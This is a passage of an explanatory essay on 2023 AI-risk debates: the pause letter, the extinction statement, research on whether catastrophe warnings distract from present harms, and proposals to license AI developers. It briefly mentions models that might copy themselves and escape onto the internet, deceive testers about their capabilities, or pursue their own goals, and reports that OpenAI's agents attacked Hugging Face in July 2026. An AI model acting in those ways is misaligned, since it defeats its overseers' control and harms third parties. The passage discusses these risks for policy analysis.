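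The institute could not have rewritten its reasons to suit both Yudkowsky and Bender, because Bender wanted the letter to leave out digital minds and Yudkowsky wanted it to make readers far more afraid of them. The measures were easier to reconcile, because watermarks and labour protections would not have conflicted with Yudkowsky's halt, and a law against exploiting data workers does not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

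### Many signers did not share the fear

For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with publicly available addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. From 143 emails they got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

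Hardly any of the letter's signatories expected a pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone did. Most did not expect an apocalypse either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names would bring publicity. One signatory had not read the whole letter.

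Signatories backed the letter because of the effects they thought it would have. Some hoped it would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down when their competitors would not. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and "you weigh it up".

A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity was reason enough not to pursue it. But many of the worries that Struckman and Kupiec collected could have come from the letter's critics. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of Kenyan content moderators, and about giant companies making fortunes from publicly funded science. Gebru and Bender had much the same complaints about the industry,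 but they denounced the letter that Winfield signed. He wanted to draw regulators' attention to AI's risks and could tolerate the institute's way of describing them, while Gebru and Bender considered that description one of the harms.

The interviews show that a signature was poor evidence of what somebody feared, but they can't establish how common Winfield's view was. About three-quarters of the emails got no contribution, people at MIT were more likely to be asked, and the early signatories were largely experts whom the institute had approached personally, unlike most of the 30,000 who signed later. The students also did most of the interviews in late April and early May, after weeks of ridicule in the press, when signatories had some reason to play down any agreement with the more alarming passages.

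### No pause, and a shorter statement

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its newsletter that no pause had followed and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. In March he had called it "quite hilarious" that people suspected Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, of trying to slow down the competition. By July, Fortune (2023) was reporting that Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI. The launch made the suspicion harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that Musk signed the letter to gain time.

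The letter may have done more for public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making deep fears about AI more respectable, citing worried voters, safety commitments the White House had obtained from companies, and a British summit on frontier AI. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter, since ChatGPT was itself alarming people. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the institute had hurt its own cause with developers by "virtue signaling".

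The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed by the progress. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. He also said that language models still made things up and that companies still hid their training data. Bender could have made both of these last two points, and Marcus had supported a slowdown because of problems like these.

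By then a second public appeal had overtaken the pause letter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no policy. According to Meyer, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the statement was short because a longer text can bury its message and "people might object to small details". The pause letter had met roughly these problems in March.

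The signers were a narrower group, mostly scientists and executives. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 at the launch. Bengio and Russell signed again, but Musk and Wozniak did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and includes a remark that Meta's leaders had not signed. Altman had criticised the pause letter in the spring. Meyer suspected that Altman and other company leaders liked the new statement because it advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do.

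Near-term-harm advocates thought this was worse than the pause letter, because the warning now came from the people selling the product. Bender tweeted that the real harms came from corporations and the people in them, and were "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The centre had said in its press release that addressing existing harms was crucial, but it left them out of the widely quoted sentence. In an editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, *Nature* warned that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build it, and let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what to regulate.

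Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the signers faced a dilemma. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated. If they thought the danger was further off, more urgent risks should come first, such as rising inequality and governments or companies using AI to take away people's freedom. The three also argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously were likely to do great damage well before any machine acted alone.

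Yudkowsky had accepted the first half of this dilemma two months earlier. Most of the signers presumably fell under the second half, but they could reply that laws and institutions take years to build, so even a distant danger can need work now. Lazar and colleagues partly agreed. They wanted governments to take precautions against future AI too, as part of a programme that began with the systems already in use. Their objections to the statement were mostly about which risks should come first, and about company heads who wanted "to both profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

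## Does warning of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics of the two public appeals of 2023, including Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, made the distraction argument, which is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Most made it in a sentence or two, without evidence. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has since explained in detail how the distraction might work, and several groups of researchers have collected data that bear on whether it happens.

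### How extinction can outweigh everything else

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that they take long-term risks seriously. But they object to ranking risks by expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by its probability. If the outcome is the loss of all future generations, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. Someone who reasons this way can admit that a biased welfare system is unjust and still never put it first.

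Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today. The expected loss is 80 million lives, and a law that cut the chance to 0.9% would save an expected eight million. If a trillion future people also count, the same law saves more than a billion. By this calculation, no audit of hiring software could do as much good as the law, even if only people alive today count.

Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% is a guess. Researchers can't observe many civilisations building superintelligence and count how many survive, so they poll experts and treat their guesses as frequencies. The method also has no good way to account for dignity or rights, whose violation many people think no benefit elsewhere can offset. And it may favour dangers that are easy to model. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, making it harder for countries to cooperate against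 any existential threat. They find this route to collapse about as plausible as an uncontrollable AI, though they accept that it needs more research.

Critics who focus on present harms think that ranking extinction above those harms suits AI companies. In their view, the risk of extinction doesn't threaten profits, which are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it kills everyone. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible without losing anything this year, whereas a rule against discrimination or a limit on a data centre's water use would cost it money now.

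This explains well why an executive might prefer to talk about extinction. It explains less well what catastrophic-risk advocates ask governments to do, since a pause or a licensing rule would immediately cost the companies a great deal. Fear of extinction also doesn't require counting people who don't exist yet. In the example above, 80 million of the expected deaths are among people now alive. But at that scale the result depends heavily on how much a given law would lower the risk, and Loi and colleagues are right that nobody has good numbers for that.

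### Does one worry crowd out another?

The argument can concern what the public worries about, where donors send their money, or how legislators spend their time. Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others. For example, a voter can easily worry about both catastrophe and present harms, but a Senate committee has a limited number of days for hearings on either.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) points out that warnings of catastrophe could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. If the amount of attention for AI's effects on society is fixed, more for catastrophic risk means less for present harms. But the warnings might also make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and present harms could then get more attention even if their share of the total shrank. Häggström, who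 works mostly on catastrophic risk, regards this as an empirical question that nobody had yet settled.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated various outcomes. In the third experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome,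 how likely it was within ten years and how serious it would be.

The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants in the third experiment rated every kind of outcome. Whichever headlines they had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

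One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. That rise could easily be chance. A drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

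A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites these experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. A rating scale also lets people report more worry about every risk, because rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower. Most importantly, none of the participants was deciding which charity to fund or which bill to schedule. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

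News coverage is mostly consistent with the experiments. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, while societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasions of privacy in 32.9%. Only 1.9% mentioned environmental harm, which supports critics who think journalists neglect AI's energy and water use.

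These figures are rough. A language model sorted the articles, and about 15% of the 1,060 decisions that the researchers checked by hand were plainly wrong. The researchers left out categories that the model handled badly, including the concentration of power, which is one of the main concerns of advocates who focus on near-term harms. They also gave a front-page interview about extinction the same weight as a short item about a chatbot's mistake.

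Warnings of extinction may simply be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced a lasting public campaign, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harm to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and advise campaigners to talk about these nearer harms.

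### What researchers write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of 3,555 papers suggests that papers on AI ethics don't spend much space arguing about warnings of catastrophe, though one might expect them to if the warnings distracted researchers. The study included all 1,775 papers published at the two main AI ethics conferences from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no comparable conferences of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work by 35 prominent laboratories and researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780.

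A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One measured engagement, meaning how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions. The other measured integration, meaning how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low, which produced four classes:

| Class | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
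| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The model could not score 19 papers because their full text was not online. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the others themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, but this meant the check was no longer independent. The exact counts for the three small classes are therefore uncertain. The count for the large class is more reliable, since 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

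Few ethics researchers, then, are writing papers to argue about extinction. But a critic could also cite the 95.4% in support of the distraction argument, because safety papers that never mention discrimination are what the critic is complaining about. The study can't show whether safety is drawing researchers or grants away from ethics, because the way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled its two collections made them almost the same size, and they didn't examine funding. Silva and Oduro found that safety overtook ethics at conferences between 2020 and 2025, which is closer to what the critics fear. But they measured shares, and a field's share can fall while the number of people working in it grows.

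### Where the money goes

Donors give much more to work on catastrophic risk. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's total grants for AI safety research at $336 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since reported committing $351 million to AI safety, security and related training in 2025 alone, according to Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Longview, another donor organisation, directed over $60 million that year, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

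The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. They committed $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work that also includes the arts and education, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The first round of grants came to just over $18 million and included $500,000 for TechEquity to hold the technology industry accountable, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. European sums are smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes support for groups that fight discrimination, biometric surveillance and the spread of data centres.

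These totals are incomplete and leave out universities and governments, but the gap is too wide to be the result of incomplete counting. It still doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. That would be true only if the donors would have spent the money on present harms had nobody warned them about extinction. This seems unlikely for Coefficient Giving, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Without AI safety, it would probably have spent more on mosquito nets, since Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default.

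Displacement is more plausible at foundations that support both causes. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also given $450,000 for meetings of scientists on AI safety (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). It might otherwise have spent that money on workers' rights, but the sum is tiny compared with the gap. The foundations announced Humanity AI more than two years after the extinction statement, so the warnings had not persuaded them to give up on present harms.

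Unequal funding can matter even if nobody's budget shrinks, because money pays for staff, reports and introductions. Loi and colleagues cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to Heinrich, but not what he did differently because of it.

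Both groups are also small next to the industry. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, written in 2024 by a member of the safety community, reported that Meta alone had thirty lobbyists working on AI. It also cited an investigation that found two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

### What lawmakers spend their time on

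Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who called the pause letter a distraction, made the same complaint about legislators while Senator Chuck Schumer was preparing the Senate's AI programme. She thought the programme relied too much on audits, which would leave poorly funded outsiders to police very rich companies. She preferred measures like the local bans on facial recognition.

The most useful data come from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out specific measures against them, usually in at least a paragraph. These are some of the results:

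| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 |

The risk that most worries people like Yudkowsky, an AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination does, so it has hardly taken over Washington's agenda. A critic could reply that dangerous capabilities and weapons are also catastrophic risks, and that each appears more often than discrimination. That reply is stronger if catastrophic-risk advocates drew attention to those two risks than if the documents reflect ordinary national security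 work, which Congress would probably have pursued anyway.

The bottom of the table supports near-term-harm advocates on a different point. Federal documents contain very little about jobs, the environment or corporate power, and almost no specific proposals on them. But loss of control gets about as few mentions, so attention to it is a poor explanation for the neglect of these topics. Hung and colleagues suggest an explanation that seems more likely, which is that people find it hard to agree on questions about who gains and who loses.

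The data have other limits. Many of the documents are bills that never passed. The collection omits general laws, such as those against employment discrimination, even where they apply to AI. Hung and colleagues give one total for the whole period, so the table can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after the warnings of 2023.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to test the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by setting it out in formal steps. In their version, talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future AI. They found little evidence that it caused any of these. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in other industries have dominated policy debates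 by playing risks down. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concede that Britain's AI safety summit that year put existential risk first, but think this is natural for an international meeting.

One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, but the reasoning is easy to check. Its main weakness is that we can't tell from an order that covers bias what a government would have done about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues show that the critics have not proved their case, but not that there was no distraction.

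### Replies from the other side

People who warn of catastrophe have also made confident claims. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) says that revealing one danger "definitively increases awareness" of similar ones, but this is as much an assertion as the opposing claim that such warnings distract from present harms. Some evidence supports the survey's claim. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on ethical problems. He also cites a review of several measures of attention and funding, which found that AI ethics gained substantially in the months after the 2023 letters. He adds that too much else was happening that year to tell what caused the gains.

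Häggström's main reply is that the quarrel about distraction obscures a more important one about whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent AI ethicist, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". Häggström says that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, whether or not the story distracts anyone, but if she is wrong, telling people to stop discussing the risk could be disastrous. He complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the danger is negligible.

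His argument is mostly persuasive, and AI's progress since he wrote in June 2024 has made very capable systems harder to dismiss as science fiction. But it doesn't fully answer AlgorithmWatch. Loi and colleagues accept that the long-term risks may be real, but still think the people who fund and publicise warnings about them have too much influence over which problems governments take up.

He also expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, and was surprised that nearly all such demands came from ethicists. Consistent with this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 1.5% of ethics papers as radical confrontation, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. But people with more money and better access have less reason to complain about being crowded out, so the difference in tone may partly reflect the difference in funding.

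Häggström would like both groups to unite against those who want faster AI development. He advises his own side to talk less about distant generations and more about the chance that AI kills people alive today. That would remove one of AlgorithmWatch's objections, though not the one about invented probabilities.

Companies can use the distraction argument too. Transformer quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted people to concentrate on "current problems" such as detecting AI-generated content instead of "speculative future risks". A labelling rule may well cost a company in Meta's position less than a limit on what it can train. This counts against the theory that talk of extinction suits the industry, since different companies evidently prefer to discuss different dangers.

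### The reverse complaint

Some catastrophic-risk advocates worry that governments will address the familiar harms and neglect the largest one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that machines replacing people is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added that those problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of omitting this statement when they quoted Hinton.

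California is the usual example. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians were not neglecting present harms, but someone who fears extinction could cite it as evidence that they were neglecting catastrophic risk. The federal documents also give some support to this second reading, since only ten of the 684 set out specific measures against an AI that pursues its own goals.

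The reverse complaint, like the original, lacks evidence. Nobody has shown that Newsom vetoed the one bill because he had signed the others, and he gave different reasons, including the burden on California's AI companies. The two causes compete more clearly when an agency has to choose between particular tasks because it lacks the staff for both. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless against a system that escapes control.

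## Why did plans to license AI developers meet objections from both sides?

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter came out, Sam Altman proposed licensing to senators as an alternative to a pause. According to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, he wanted a new federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Many near-term-harm advocates suspected that licensing rules designed by AI companies would protect those companies. Catastrophic-risk advocates mostly liked the idea of licensing, and those who criticised it generally thought it was too weak.

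### From application to refusal

Two more detailed proposals followed within four months. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as the most preventive of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing in a short framework for a future law (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023).

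The proposals differed on which developers would need a license. Altman had only the most capable models in mind. The senators would have required licenses for general-purpose models like GPT-4 and for models with high-risk uses such as face recognition, presumably including quite small ones.

Anderljung and colleagues described two possible licences. To train a frontier model, a developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the risks beforehand. To release the model widely, the developer would need test results showing whether the model could do dangerous things, such as design a biochemical weapon, and how reliably it did what its developers and users intended. Outside experts would check the work. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and he too wanted independent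 audits. The senators' conditions were testing before release, risk management, controls on data and a programme for reporting harmful incidents.

Altman's new agency or the senators' "independent oversight body" would then decide. Anderljung and colleagues took no position on which agency should decide. Christina Montgomery, who testified for IBM beside Altman, did not want a new agency. She thought existing regulators could write rules for particular uses of AI, though she accepted that they lacked resources.

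For the decision itself, Anderljung and colleagues gave an example with four possible outcomes:

| Result of the risk assessment | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk extremely unlikely | Release the model without extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Release it, monitor it closely for perhaps 12 months, and keep copies away from high-risk parties |
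| Some severe risks, but also some safe uses | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Keep it unreleased, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

If the application were refused, the developer might need permission even to keep experimenting with the model. If it were approved, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment every few months. The senators did not say what would happen to a company whose application failed or how it could appeal, which a real law would have to specify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how developers might challenge licensing in American courts, concludes that the government must define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. It also finds that free-speech law may protect some models or their outputs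 but does not rule out regulation.

Neither Altman nor Anderljung's group was asking for licences straight away. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that his scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, and not for systems with the capabilities of 2023 models. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing that year's systems could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators' plan did cover existing systems, and that only companies with licences would be able to work on models like GPT-4.

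### Which objections could a better licence answer?

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise". In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she predicted that companies would get licences, carry on as before and face no real liability when their systems went wrong. She also complained that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future", which fairly describes Altman's answer to Hirono.

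This objection depends almost entirely on how legislators write the law. Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley combined their proposed licence with a right for victims to sue AI companies. They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

Regulatory capture is harder to prevent by design. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had also criticised the pause letter, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the lobbying for licences was a form of capture. They expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. An exchange at the May hearing shows how capture might begin. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, Altman said he loved his current job but offered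 to recommend other people.

The senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a mandatory waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies, and a role for many interest groups in writing the rules. These measures would make it harder for companies to buy influence, but an honest official who understood a model less well than the applicant did would still have to take much of the application on trust. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that weak expertise makes capture more likely.

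Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai and a supporter of open-source AI, replied directly to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He objected that a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing models. He thought the licensing board that granted permission would be undemocratic and might become the most powerful group in the world. How much licensing would hinder newcomers depends on its design. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers, and a licence that applied only to the most expensive models would not affect most small companies. By Howard's own estimate, joining the leading developers already cost about $100 million, so the expense was keeping out far more companies than a licence would.

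Howard's other main argument applies however legislators design the licence, because a licence meant to stop dangerous models from spreading cannot also let everyone download them. He argued that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a general-purpose model is to limit the public to a restricted service like ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model, and if AI became extremely powerful, so would they. Unlike many critics of licensing, Howard took the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, and he argued that it made licensing more dangerous.

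Howard instead proposed regulating how people use models, with advance safety checks for AI connected to some kinds of sensitive infrastructure. He also proposed considering open release of even the most powerful models, because he trusted that most people would use them to create and protect. This seems too hopeful for biological weapons, where one attacker could do enormous damage before defenders caught up. Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But a rule about what customers do with AI would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

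Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that a government could enforce licensing while training costs kept falling, the same doubt they had raised about the pause. Training an image-recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of 2023, needed 384 chips for 60 days, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. At the rental prices they quoted, the cost would have been about $0.8 million to $2.3 million before any bulk discount. They concluded that licensing could provide a few years' delay at most, unless governments adopted ever harsher surveillance of computing. Better drafting of the rules cannot fix this, because regulators do not control training costs. Still, a few years could matter a lot to someone who thinks safety research needs time.

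Kapoor and Narayanan argued that developers could easily evade licensing, but also warned that it would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best AI. These claims are in some tension, since a rule that is easy to evade will not do much to concentrate the market. They could both be true if universities and honest start-ups obeyed the law while criminals did not, but then each problem would be smaller than it seems when considered alone.

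The critics expected concentration among AI developers to cause specific harms. For example, one person could be rejected by every employer if they all screened applicants with the same model, and a security flaw in one model could expose thousands of apps. But thousands of apps already relied on GPT-3.5 without any licensing law. Governments would need competition policy to address concentration whether or not they licensed developers, although a badly designed licence could make it worse.

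Kapoor and Narayanan rejected licensing outright, and Howard rejected it for developing models. Despite its title, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues only that licensing is not enough on its own, particularly if it covers only models above a certain level of capability. Other opponents wanted much less regulation of any kind. The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson said that an "FDA for algorithms" (a reference to the US Food and Drug Administration) was a recipe for technological stagnation. They could have joined Howard in a coalition against licensing, but not in a campaign for the liability rules he preferred.

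### Did the industry capture the debate?

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park, where the major AI labs agreed in principle to have some models tested before release. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, its executive director, Amba Kak, said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and warned that if companies set the tone, governments would pass regulation that entrenched them further.

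Kak objected to who led the discussion, and her argument does not imply that testing is a bad idea. Her prediction about regulation has not come true for licensing, because no licensing law followed. Altman also stopped asking for one. Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony of May 2025 as "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. He talked about American innovation and continuing to do what had worked.

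This doesn't fit well with the theory that OpenAI wanted licensing to shut out competitors, since the company would have had little reason to give up so soon. It fits better with a looser version of Kak's charge, that OpenAI asked for regulation to gain influence over the discussion. Altman may also have changed his mind, or adjusted to a less sympathetic government.

### A licence that might be too easy to get

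People worried about catastrophe rarely opposed licensing outright. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for government approval of frontier models, quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime". He wanted guarantees of security before companies deployed the most capable models.

Critics on this side doubted how much a licence could guarantee. A regulator can only require tests that exist, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that these were immature. In 2023 nobody had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and measuring whether people could control a model was an open research problem. A test may show that a model can help design a weapon, but a model that passes could still have an ability that the testers failed to bring out, or could have deceived them about what it could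 do.

Officials would find it even harder to decide whether to license training, because there would be no model to test yet. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers would learn to predict dangerous capabilities from a model's training data, its algorithm and the amount of computation. Without such predictions, the regulator could check a developer's security and paperwork, but not whether the model would have the dangerous capabilities that most worry catastrophic-risk advocates.

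These advocates would probably object most to the second row of the table, where a developer may release a model despite considerable uncertainty and monitor it for a year. This is reasonable for a product whose failures people can notice and repair. But if the risk is that nobody will be able to control the model, monitoring could reveal the problem too late.

People who want AI development to stop have a further reason to distrust licensing. By issuing licences, a government would officially approve the race to build AI and give the licensed companies a legal position to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide halt, for instance, left no room for licensed companies. But his plan conflicts only with licences that officials actually grant. If applicants had to prove that nobody could lose control of their model, and no one knew how to prove it, officials would have to refuse every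 application, and the licensing requirement would work as a halt. Supporters of a halt therefore have much more reason to oppose lenient licences than licensing in general.

### The drug regulator as a model

Some advocates focused on near-term harms wanted a stricter burden of proof than Altman or Anderljung's group had proposed. In August 2023, AI Now, Accountable Tech and EPIC published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*. According to Accountable Tech's announcement, they wanted companies to prove at each phase of a system's life that it was not harmful. PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* reports that they used drug approval as their example and wanted strong requirements before deployment for both large AI models and automated decision systems.

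This is consistent with West's attack on licensing three months earlier, because she had objected to a licence that would let companies carry on as usual, while the three groups were asking for a test that companies might fail. The groups also wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, and did not trust large technology companies to write new ones.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a drug on people must first submit its study design, the results of animal tests, the lead investigator's qualifications and a review board's approval, according to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*. It cannot market the drug to doctors until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

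AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examined whether FDA-style regulation would work for AI. West and Kak, who wrote its introduction, started the project in early 2023, before Altman's testimony. The institute concluded that regulation is potentially most powerful before a product goes on sale, because companies that need approval to reach the market have a strong incentive to comply. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still monitor it and order recalls, but is much less effective.

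The institute was particularly interested in the rule that drug companies must show that their products work, in addition to showing that they are safe. Before the FDA existed, people knew little about how most drugs worked, and companies had little reason to find out. A similar rule for AI would require developers to explain what social problem their system addresses and give evidence of its benefit. The institute thought some uses of AI might fail such a test. Most proposals from people worried about catastrophe did not address benefits, although Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, wanted developers to show that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before getting a licence.

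AI Now acknowledged that the FDA's requirements reduce competition between drug companies, that staff move back and forth between the agency and the industry, and that the fees companies pay for reviews give them leverage. Kapoor and Narayanan expected much the same faults in AI licensing, but AI Now thought there was still a good deal to learn from the FDA. AI Now took no position on whether the United States needed a new AI agency.

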